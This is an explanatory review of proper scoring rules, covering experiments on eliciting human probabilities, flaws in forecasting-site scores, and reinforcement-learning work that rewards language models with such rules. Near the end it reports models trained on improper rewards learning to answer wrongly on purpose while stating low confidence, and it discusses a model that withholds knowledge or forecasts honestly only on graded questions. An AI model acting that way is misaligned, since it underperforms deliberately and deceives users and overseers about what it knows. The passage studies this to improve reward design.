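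Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, repeated that experiment with 120 people in Melbourne, paying half of them by the Brier score and half in lottery chances. Participants knew how many of the 100 balls in each urn were red. A separate task identified those who were risk-averse. For urns that were not evenly split, the risk-averse participants' reports were on average 0.19 away from 0.5 under the Brier score and 0.25 away under the lottery. Honest reports would have been 0.325 away, so the lottery removed less than half of the shortfall. Risk-neutral participants' reports did not differ significantly between the two methods, as the theory predicts.

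### When explaining the incentives made reports less honest

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people become more honest when they can see how the lottery rewards each report. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the probability, between 20% and 80%, that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, and their first task was to report that probability. The researchers told everyone that the most accurate report gave the best chance of winning $8, but varied what else they showed them.

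| Information about the payment | People | False reports | False reports when the probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 60 | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 59 | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A short description of the procedure, without numbers | 60 | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details | 60 | 21.7% | 20.3% |

A false report here is any number other than the one the participant had just seen. Few were small slips, since the average false report in the first group was 17 percentage points off. When the true probability was not 50%, 54% of that group's false reports lay between the true probability and 50%, and 33% lay between the true probability and the nearer extreme. The tendency to report towards 50% disappeared when participants were not given the payment details.

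Another 60 people started without the numbers but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, but it reanalyses the same data, so it is not independent evidence.

Risk aversion does not explain the result, because people's choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their false reports. Several participants wrote that they stayed at or near 50% because that report gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked. Confusion about overall chances explains part of the effect, since the calculator reduced the errors. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the same pairs of lotteries without mentioning beliefs, and most failed to choose the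 pair with the best overall chance.

The penalty for hedging was also tiny. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowered the chance of winning by one percentage point, which was worth 8 cents. The experimenters paid for only about one decision in fifteen, so the expected cost was about half a cent. The proofs that the scoring rule rewards honesty still hold here, because they require only that the honest report earn the most on average, by any margin.

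The 60 people who knew least about the payments were the most honest, and only one of them asked for the details. The exact shape of the scoring rule can't have motivated people who had not seen it. They may have trusted the statement that accuracy paid, or had no particular reason to report anything else. A grader who wants honest probabilities from people may do better to tell them, truthfully, that honesty pays than to show them the payment details.

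The distortion also appeared when people reported their own beliefs. Danz and colleagues asked 147 students how likely they were to have come first of four in an arithmetic contest. Among students who weren't given the payment details, women put their chance 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well. Among those who were, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a researcher using only that group would have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

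These experiments show that paying people by score can pull their reports towards 0.5. None of them paid people by how their forecasts ranked, so they do not test contest models' prediction that such payment pushes reports towards 0 and 1.

### The 2017 basketball contest

At least one entrant in a 2017 Kaggle contest reasoned as those models assume. Entrants gave a probability for every possible pairing in the US college basketball championship, and the top five won prizes. Witkowski and colleagues quote an interview that the winner, Andrew Landgraf, gave to Kaggle. He had built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

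This is unusually direct evidence of intent, but it does not show that the strategy caused the win. Landgraf may also have had an excellent model of basketball, or good luck, and measuring the strategy's effect would require the score of the honest entry he did not submit. Either way, he chose the probabilities he gave the organisers partly for their effect on his rank.

### The flaw in Good Judgment Open's score

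Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used a score that entrants could gain from by misreporting their beliefs, even if they ignored their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that this score was not proper and that other sites on the same software had the same flaw.

Forecasters on these sites can change their probabilities while a question is open. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days they had a forecast in place, then multiplied that average by the share of the days the question was open that their forecasts covered. Because a question closed when its event happened, the first few days determined the whole score if the event happened early, but were a small part of a long average if it did not happen.

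In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise it never happens and the question closes after a year. The forecaster reports *p* for the first two weeks and 0 after that, so

expected score = 0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

where lower is better. The best report is 0.74, although the forecaster believes 0.1. It brings the expected score down from 0.081 to 0.026. This is the problem of outcome weights described earlier, with a weight of 1 on "yes" and 2/52 on "no".

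The distortion grows as the first period gets shorter. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a question that otherwise runs for two years. Sempere and Lawsen give the best first-day report as 99.86%, but this seems to be a mistake, since their method gives 88%. Either number would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether an event such as a war was about to happen.

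The remedy is to weight every day equally, even if the question closes early. In the first example, an event that happened after two weeks would then get a weight of 2/52 instead of 1. Both outcomes would have the same weight, so the best report would be 0.1. Metaculus already did this in 2021. One drawback is that forecasters earn few points on questions that resolve early, which surprised new users often enough that Metaculus added an explanation to its help page.

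Good Judgment, the company that runs the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during IARPA's forecasting tournament, but that the other participants had voted against correcting it. By 2021 the company used a proper score on its in-house platform for superforecasters but still used the flawed one on the public site. It recruited new superforecasters from the top 2% of the public site, so the flaw could affect whom it selected.

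Some evidence suggests that forecasters responded to the incentive. On a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, the crowd's probability began too high and then fell, as the flawed score would encourage. Sempere and Lawsen do not think people did this deliberately. Forecasters may have learned from their scores, or those who happened to start high may have risen in the rankings. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one question and people could have overestimated the chance of change for reasons unrelated to the score.

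A forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, another site with the same score, commented that a "yes" on a question about antitrust lawsuits would earn a lot of points, while a "no" would probably take years to arrive, by which time the forecaster would no longer care.

The flaw might also have affected research on combining forecasts. The Good Judgment team won the IARPA tournament partly by moving its combined probabilities closer to 0 or 1, and the flawed score sometimes rewards this even when the original probabilities are correct. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question's planned life and no chance after that. Reporting 0.75 for the first half gets an expected score of 0.150, which is better than the 0.168 for reporting 0.6 because lower scores are better. Sempere and Lawsen think the overall effect was small. They cite Good Judgment's claim that its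 superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team, a lead too large for the flaw to explain.

### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

Even a proper score can reward forecasters for avoiding hard questions. If a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.09, answering any question with a true probability between 0.1 and 0.9 makes its expected average worse, even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly. A report between 0.3 and 0.7 is certain to make the average worse, because it scores above 0.09 whatever the outcome. The forecaster should still be honest on the questions it answers, but its average will depend partly on which ones it chose. Organisers can prevent this by requiring an answer to every question.

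Comparing forecasters on the same question also reduces the advantage of picking easy questions. Metaculus does this with its peer score, which is the forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average logarithmic score of the other forecasters.

| Report | Peer score if it happens | Peer score if it does not | Expected peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.010 | +0.059 | +0.025 |
| 0.8 | +0.144 | −0.347 | −0.003 |

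As in the competitive scoring scheme described earlier, forecasters maximize their expected peer score, on one question or in total, by reporting honestly.

However, the first row shows that a report of 0.7 beats the rivals' average score whatever the outcome. A forecaster that knew nothing about the question could earn the same points by averaging the two visible reports. Sempere and Lawsen prove the equivalent result for a relative Brier score. A positive peer score is therefore weak evidence of independent knowledge if forecasters can see the crowd's prediction before they answer.

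The older points system that Metaculus used in 2021 also rewarded copying. Lawsen and Sempere report that one of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by repeating the crowd's median on every question. At least one person in the top ten did worse than the crowd's prediction on the average question, and presumably reached that rank by answering a great many questions.

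### Turning scores into prizes

Paying a fixed amount per peer-score point would keep honest forecasting optimal for risk-neutral entrants, but those with negative totals would owe money. Organisers usually prefer to divide a fixed sum among the better forecasters, which can restore the incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose a tournament divides a fixed prize pool among entrants with positive total scores, in proportion to the squares of those scores. This favours the strongest entrants without giving everything to one winner. With one question left, an entrant believes the probability is 0.7 and all its rivals report 0.5. If there are enough rivals that their combined share hardly changes, the entrant's best report depends on the points it already has.

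| Total peer score before the last question | Best report, belief 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.71 |

Because the prize depends on the square of an entrant's total score, gaining a point adds more to the prize than losing one removes. An entrant with a total of 1 should put as much probability as possible on the event, because the prize cannot fall below zero. With a total of 10, the distortion is small, but an entrant who gains 0.1 per question needs a hundred questions to reach that total. Honest forecasts therefore maximize the expected prize only approximately, and only for entrants with high totals, even though they maximize the expected peer score.

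Paying only the top few forecasters has a similar effect. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions about quantities, in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 rivals. The forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time by misstating the uncertainty in two of the five forecasts. With about ten questions or more, distorting any one forecast offered much less gain.

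Prizes also give entrants a reason to keep useful information to themselves. One of Metaculus's top ten forecasters described commenting less over time to Sempere and Lawsen, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because sharing brought no benefit. Nine of the top ten had commented on at most 21% of the questions they answered. An honest probability can still earn the best expected score under these conditions, but other forecasters do not see the evidence behind it.

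### Telling exaggeration from overconfidence

Suppose a tournament entrant reports 0.9 on many questions and 80% of those events happen. The entrant may have believed 0.8 and exaggerated to win, or believed 0.9 and been overconfident, and the record would be the same either way. We know Landgraf's strategy only because he described it, and the comment on CSET-Foretell is a similarly unusual disclosure.

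Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers supply the probability. But the events are artificial, and a participant who misreports may lose less than a cent. People might hedge less if it cost them a month's salary, or if they had spent weeks studying the question. Experiments with small prizes cannot settle this, and in tournaments with large prizes, researchers rarely know what the forecasters believed.

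An organiser could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning entrants in a real tournament to payment by score or payment by rank. Overconfidence should be about equally common in both groups, so if reports were more extreme in the group paid by rank, the payment would be the likely cause. But Danz and colleagues' results suggest that payment by score may itself pull reports towards 0.5, so the difference could come from either payment. A third group, paid a flat fee and asked for honest probabilities, would help show which payment had moved the reports.

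## Training experiments with scoring rules as rewards for language models

People have to understand a scoring rule, or at least trust it, before it can change what they report, but a language model doesn't, because training changes the model directly to make reports that scored well more likely. The training method, which turns scores into changes in the model, must therefore preserve the scoring rule's incentive. One popular method does not, because of a single division in its calculations.

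### From a score to a change in the model

Most of the experiments use some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics problems. For forecasting, it works as follows:

1. The model gets a question and writes several separate answers. Each contains its own reasoning and ends in a probability. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
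2. A program scores each probability against the known outcome.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely, including their reasoning, and answers with below-average scores less likely.

Standard GRPO also divides each difference in step 3 by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how spread out they are.

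Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7, and the model's four answers are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows how strongly each answer is encouraged (+) or discouraged (−) when the reward is the negative Brier score. The last two columns average over many questions with similar evidence, of which 70% resolve "yes".

| Report | Push if the event happens | Push if it does not | Average push | Average push after dividing |
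|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.135 | +0.265 | −0.015 | −0.63 |
| 0.6 | −0.045 | +0.155 | +0.015 | −0.12 |
| 0.8 | +0.075 | −0.125 | +0.015 | +0.38 |
| 0.9 | +0.105 | −0.295 | −0.015 | +0.37 |

Without the division, training favours 0.6 and 0.8 equally, as it should, because both are 0.1 away from 0.7. Dividing makes training discourage 0.6 and encourage 0.9.

Subtracting the group's average score is harmless because, for a given outcome, it takes the same amount from every answer. It resembles the competitive scheme that gives each forecaster its own score minus the others' average. Unlike a prize for the top rank, it adds no bonus for overtaking a rival. Ye and colleagues prove that, on average, the subtraction leaves the direction of the update unchanged and multiplies its size by 1 − 1/*G*, where *G* is the number of answers in the group. The update shrinks because each answer's own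 score is part of the average.

The signal in the table is also noisy. The average pushes are 0.015, while pushes from a single outcome reach almost 0.3. If the evidence supports 0.7, reporting 0.8 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, but it takes about 340 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

### How dividing by the spread moves the target

In the example, the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.096 if the event happens and 0.222 if it does not. Dividing by it therefore magnifies the push after a "yes" more than twice as much as after a "no". This has the same effect as weighting the two outcomes differently, which changes the best report under any strictly proper rule.

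Ye and colleagues give a formula for the new target, which also covers questions with more than two possible answers:

tilted target for outcome *k* = [*q*(*k*)/(*σ*(*k*) + *ε*)] / [sum over all outcomes *j* of *q*(*j*)/(*σ*(*j*) + *ε*)]

Here *q*(*k*) is the probability that the evidence supports for outcome *k*, *σ*(*k*) is the standard deviation of the scores when *k* is the outcome, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, leaving out *ε*, the target for "yes" is

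(0.7/0.096) / (0.7/0.096 + 0.3/0.222) = 0.84

so training pushes the model towards 0.84 instead of 0.7.

The target then moves as the model's reports change. When the reports are all close to some value *m*, the standard deviations for "yes" and "no" are in the ratio 1 − *m* to *m*, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. The odds of the tilted target therefore equal the odds supported by the evidence multiplied by the odds of the current reports. If the evidence supports 0.7 and the reports are around 0.7, the target is again 0.84. Once the reports reach 0.84, the target is 0.93, and it keeps rising above the reports until they reach the highest value allowed.

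The tilt sometimes makes the target less extreme than the honest report. If the evidence supports 0.7 but the model's reports start around 0.3, the target is 0.5. On a yes/no question this is temporary, because the target rises again as the reports do. With three or more outcomes, the tilt can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. The tilt disappears only when the standard deviation is the same for every outcome, as it is in the yes/no example when the reports are centred on 0.5.

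The formula describes the average update for a very large group of answers, all based on the same evidence. Real groups are smaller, and when a model does its own research, each answer may be based on different articles. Experiments are needed to measure how much the tilt matters in practice.

### Overconfidence in simulated and biological data

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first tested the division in a simulation where they knew the true probabilities. They generated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers. In place of a language model, they used a table that selected one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category and was rewarded with the logarithmic score.

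With standard GRPO, which divides by the spread of the scores, the model ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. Without that division, its reports came close to the true rates. Two other methods that do not divide by the spread also gave well-calibrated models: REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average score of the other answers, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict the score.

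The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and laboratory results. Biologists had reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes one at a time and measured how the cells responded. The model had to state the probability that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The test used genes that were not in the training questions.

| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Accuracy, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
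|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Calibration error here is expected calibration error, and accuracy is the share of correct calls when any report above 0.5 counts as "yes". The division made calibration far worse but hardly changed accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The forecasts also became less useful for ranking. AUC on the simulated questions fell from 0.82 to 0.75 because categories with rates of 0.55 and 0.95 both got forecasts of 0.99.

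The gene comparison somewhat disadvantages standard GRPO. For every other model, Bereket and Leskovec used the version that did best on validation questions. They took the GRPO model from the same point in training to see where the method would end up, although its validation score had begun to fall much earlier. A developer who stopped training early would have had a less overconfident model, but the method would still have been pushing it toward overconfidence.

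They also tested whether clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model, biases the forecasts. In the simulation, even a very tight limit made almost no difference to calibration.

### AlphaBet's search for evidence

Ye and colleagues applied the corrected method to a model that does its own research. They started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, and trained it on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event on several dates before the event resolved, which gave 3,965 training tasks. They scored every forecast of an event against the same outcome, but the honest probability could differ from date to date as the evidence changed.

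An example with the Brier score shows how they divide the shortfall into an information gap and a reporting gap. Suppose the full archive supports 0.9 for half of a set of questions and 0.5 for the other half. The model can't tell the two halves apart from the articles it finds, which support 0.7 for every question, but it reports 0.8. On the 0-to-1 scale, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. Together they make the expected score 0.05 worse than it would be with a complete search and honest reports.

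The trained model did better on new events from March to May 2026. These Brier scores are summed over all possible answers.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo (230 events) | FutureX (343 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
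| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Before training, the model scored only slightly better on Forecast-Dojo than a forecaster that gave every answer the same probability. After training, it was about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo but still behind it on FutureX. It was also well behind the prediction market, whose average logarithmic score on Forecast-Dojo was better by about 0.40.

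To separate the two gaps, Ye and colleagues saved the articles each version of the model had found, then asked both versions to forecast from those articles without searching further.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| After training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

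The articles found by the trained model improved the score by about 0.015, whether the original or the trained model read them. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. Roughly four fifths of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, and one fifth from finding better evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had not taken part in the training, also forecast slightly better when given the trained model's articles.

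The trained model may still not have made full use of its articles. GPT-5.6 Terra scored better with the same articles (0.612 versus 0.628). But it also scored better than the trained model when neither had articles, so it may have been drawing on background knowledge.

Ye and colleagues also reproduced the training method of Chandak and colleagues, which gives the model a fixed set of articles. The resulting model scored 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, worse than before training, but it improved on FutureX. It made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training, which may have worsened its Forecast-Dojo result. The scoring may also have worsened it, because the model gave a probability for only one answer and the researchers had to divide the remaining probability equally among the others.

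### The division tested on real forecasts

Ye and colleagues then trained the same model with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the logarithmic score. These are the final models' Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo, after 39 training steps.

| Reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it | Invalid answers with it | Invalid answers without it |
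|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

With the division, training made the model's Brier score worse than its starting value of 0.731. The first row exaggerates the effect on probabilities, because every invalid answer received the worst possible score of 2. Without the invalid answers, the two scores would be roughly 0.71 and 0.67, less than half as far apart as before. The second row is a cleaner comparison because the two models gave almost the same number of invalid answers.

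The researchers therefore also compared only the forecasts that were valid in both versions. The division still significantly worsened the Brier and logarithmic scores under both rewards, but it did not significantly change accuracy. In Murphy's decomposition, most of the harm came from calibration error and little from resolution. The models had become overconfident, as in the gene experiment, although the formula for the tilted target also allows other distortions.

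Ye and colleagues used a different kind of clipping, treating any probability below 0.001 for the correct answer as 0.001 to keep the logarithmic reward finite. They prove that this makes the scoring rule improper. On a yes/no question, a forecaster that thinks "yes" has a probability of 0.002 gets an expected score of −0.0144 by reporting 0.002 and −0.0138 by reporting 0. Reporting 0 is better for every belief up to about 0.0027. Turtel and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping reported probabilities away from both 0 and 1. The main AlphaBet models used the Brier score, which stays finite without a floor.

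### Five proper rules, one model

With the division removed, every strictly proper rule has the same ideal optimum, but the choice of rule might still affect what a model learns in a limited time. Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, one with each of the rules introduced earlier. Each version trained for 200 steps on the same 7,076 questions, with eight answers per question. The researchers then tested each version on 965 other questions, sampling five answers to each.

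The last three columns of the table show each version's improvement over the untrained model, divided into three parts with the bias-information-noise model. Each part is a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, and positive numbers are improvements. The "low thresholds" rule puts most of its weight on small probabilities, and the "middle thresholds" rule on probabilities near 0.5.

| Reward | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Average length (tokens) | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
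|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Low thresholds | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Middle thresholds | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 | | | |

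All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly. Most of the gain came from removing the untrained model's bias, which seems to have been a tendency to give too many events a high probability. Taking the median of five answers from the untrained model lowered the Brier score to 0.179 and achieved about a third of the best trained models' gain.

The rule with its weight near 0.5 did worst, possibly because it penalizes errors in low probabilities so little. The penalty for a small misreport is about 1,300 times smaller when the honest probability is 0.1 than when it is 0.5. Only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", so low probabilities mattered a lot. The rule is still strictly proper, and with unlimited data and training, its tiny penalties would be enough to get low probabilities right.

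The differences between the other four rules are too small to rank them. The main comparison used only one model per rule, trained with a single random seed. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for the Brier and logarithmic rewards, the models trained on the logarithmic score had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, reversing the order in the table. The three models trained on the Brier score ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a much larger spread than the gap between the two averages.

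The difference in how these two rewards improved the forecasts was more consistent. Over the three repeats, the models trained on the Brier score again had more information, and those trained on the logarithmic score had less bias and less noise. "Information" here means how closely the forecasts followed the outcomes, after allowing for bias and noise, not access to more facts, since every model received the same news summaries.

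The longest answers were about seven times as long as the shortest, and the two models that wrote the most also gained the most information. The scoring rule may have improved the forecasts by encouraging longer reasoning, or the extra length may have been an accident of one training run. The study kept the number of answers equal but not their length, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

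Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. The company has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of training works, which is a reason to want independent replication of the improvement over the untrained model. However, it has no obvious reason to favour one scoring rule over another.

Properness determines which report would maximize a model's expected score, but the two sets of experiments show that what the model learns to report also depends on other parts of training. The division can make a different report optimal. Even when it does not, the rule's weighting, the number of questions and the randomness of training affect how close the model gets to the optimal report.

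### When outcomes teach too little

Training on outcomes can also fail completely. In the University of Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small Qwen models on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia pages, but they ended up forecasting 50% for every question, with a Brier score of 0.25. Levy thought single outcomes were too noisy for training on this scale.

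To test the effect of noise, Levy used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model learned from the correct answers. Another learned from random outcomes of "100" or "0", with the correct answer as the hidden percentage chance of "100". A problem with the answer 60 therefore gave "100" with probability 0.6 and "0" otherwise. After 512 problems, the first model gave the correct number about 75% of the time. The second averaged about 65%, no better than the 67.5% of a model rewarded only for using the right format.

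Levy kept GRPO's division in these experiments, but regrets this in a later note because it weakens the results. In the mathematics test, the division would have pushed answers of 60 towards 100, so it may have caused some of the harm blamed on noise. It is less likely to explain the models that always answered 50%, because it would normally have moved them away from the middle. Turtel and colleagues improved a larger model by training on outcomes alone, with more questions and without the division.

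Levy had more success with market prices as the target, training models on 512 popular Polymarket questions and rewarding them for probabilities close to the current price. Even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. A price is less noisy than an outcome, but rewarding a model for matching it would teach a model that knew more than the market to leave its extra knowledge out of the forecast. If the model has good evidence for 0.9 and can tell that the market price is 0.6, it earns the most reward by reporting 0.6.

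### Rewarding an answer and the confidence in it

Another use of scoring rules is to make a model state how likely its own answer is to be right. Developers often train models on mathematics or factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, and a model gains nothing by admitting that it is unsure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term for the model's stated confidence *c*:

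reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Chandak and colleagues' reward for open-ended forecasts has the same form.

The Brier term alone would be a bad reward here, because the model can influence the event it is forecasting. It could give an answer that was certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. The extra point for a correct answer prevents this. If an answer has probability *b* of being right and the model reports that probability honestly, its expected reward is

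*b* − *b*(1 − *b*) = *b*²

This rises with *b*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and then stating its real confidence.

Changing the weight or type of the scoring term can make the reward favor wrong answers. Doubling the Brier term makes the expected reward *b*(2*b* − 1), which is negative whenever *b* is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0, so it beats an honest attempt on those questions. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score causes the same problem whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

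Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to vary how much of that information the model had.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
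| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Brier term added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term to the reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and hardly affected accuracy. It also made the model's stated confidence better at telling right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUC from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.69. On six tests unlike the training questions, calibration improved less but still by a large amount, whereas training for correct answers alone made it worse. A separate model trained to judge the answers reduced calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.07, so most of the benefit there did not depend on training one model both to answer and to judge. The separate model generalized less well to other tests, where its calibration error was 0.24.

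The later papers *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) and *RL-ARC* (2026) both build on this reward, but that is weaker support than repeating the original experiment. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the reward more directly in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, comparing it with other rewards on HotpotQA and on collections of mathematics problems.

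Tan and colleagues prove that if the Brier term had any more weight than Damani and colleagues gave it, a model could earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. In their experiments, models trained with some of the rewards that allow this learned to answer certain questions wrongly and state low confidence, while models trained with safe rewards did not.

They also designed safe rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. An honest report still earns the highest expected reward under each of them, but the trained models tended to err in the direction that was punished less. This is a further sign that a rule's shape matters when training falls short of the optimum.

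### Knowledge that the reward never reaches

The models that answered wrongly on purpose are these experiments' closest example of a model holding back its ability. The researchers could detect this because they had the correct answers and could compare models trained with different rewards, a check that a forecasting record does not provide.

A proper reward discourages withholding only if the model sometimes reports what it knows. Suppose a model's evidence supports 0.9, but it reports 0.5 in all eight answers to a question. Every answer gets the same score, which is also the group's average, so training neither encourages nor discourages any of them, even though reporting 0.9 would have improved the model's expected score. If the model reported 0.9 in one answer out of a hundred, about 8% of groups of eight would include such a report, and training would gradually make it more common.

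This pressure also applies only to questions like those used in training. A model that could tell graded questions from ungraded ones could forecast honestly on the graded ones and give uninformative forecasts on the rest without losing any reward. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the trained models did this, but none of the experiments was designed to test for it.

Even AlphaBet's exchange of articles does not settle the question. The trained model got more from the same articles than the untrained one, but it may have learned to weigh evidence better, or it may have started to report conclusions that the untrained model also reached but left out of its forecasts. The first explanation is much more natural, but both would produce the same scores. To test for withholding, researchers would have to give a model a fact whose effect on the probability they knew and a reason to hide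 it, then check whether training with a proper score made the forecasts reflect that fact.

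## Benchmark and tournament records of AI forecasters

ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has continually added new questions and scored the forecasts submitted on them since 2024. Its record includes forecasts by superforecasters.

Every two weeks it releases 500 yes/no questions. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A program writes the other half, called dataset questions, from templates. A typical one asks whether there will be more riots in the Philippines over 30 days than the recent average. An entrant's overall score is the average of its scores on the two halves, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. One leaderboard tests models on their own. The other, the tournament leaderboard,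 also accepts systems that search the news or combine several models, and gives them the market's price on each market question.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) first compared people and models on the same 200 questions, and the superforecasters clearly beat the best model. The superforecasters answered in July 2024 and have not taken part since. The newest models have answered none of the same questions, so a comparison of plain average Brier scores would depend on whose questions were easier.

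On market questions, ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.18 on questions where the market averages 0.20, and another averages 0.06 on questions where the market averages 0.05. The first ranks higher despite its worse raw score, because it did 0.02 better than the market and the second did 0.01 worse.

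Dataset questions have no market price. ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them, using the model

Brier score = difficulty of the question + weakness of the forecaster + chance

Forecasters who answered both old and new questions make it possible to compare scores across the two sets. Suppose an older AI model scored 0.04 worse than the superforecasters in 2024 and 0.03 worse than a new model in 2026. The superforecasters would then be estimated to score 0.01 better than the new model, although the two never answered the same question. But the older model's knowledge goes out of date, which makes the new model look better than it is. ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate question difficulty more than a year after its training data ends.

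The institute also tested the adjustment in simulations where it knew the true order of the forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, a pseudonym, 2026) reports that the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. This supports the method, but a simulation cannot show that a chain of comparisons across two years of real questions works equally well.

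### The claim of parity

In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November. In July 2026, before the projected date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

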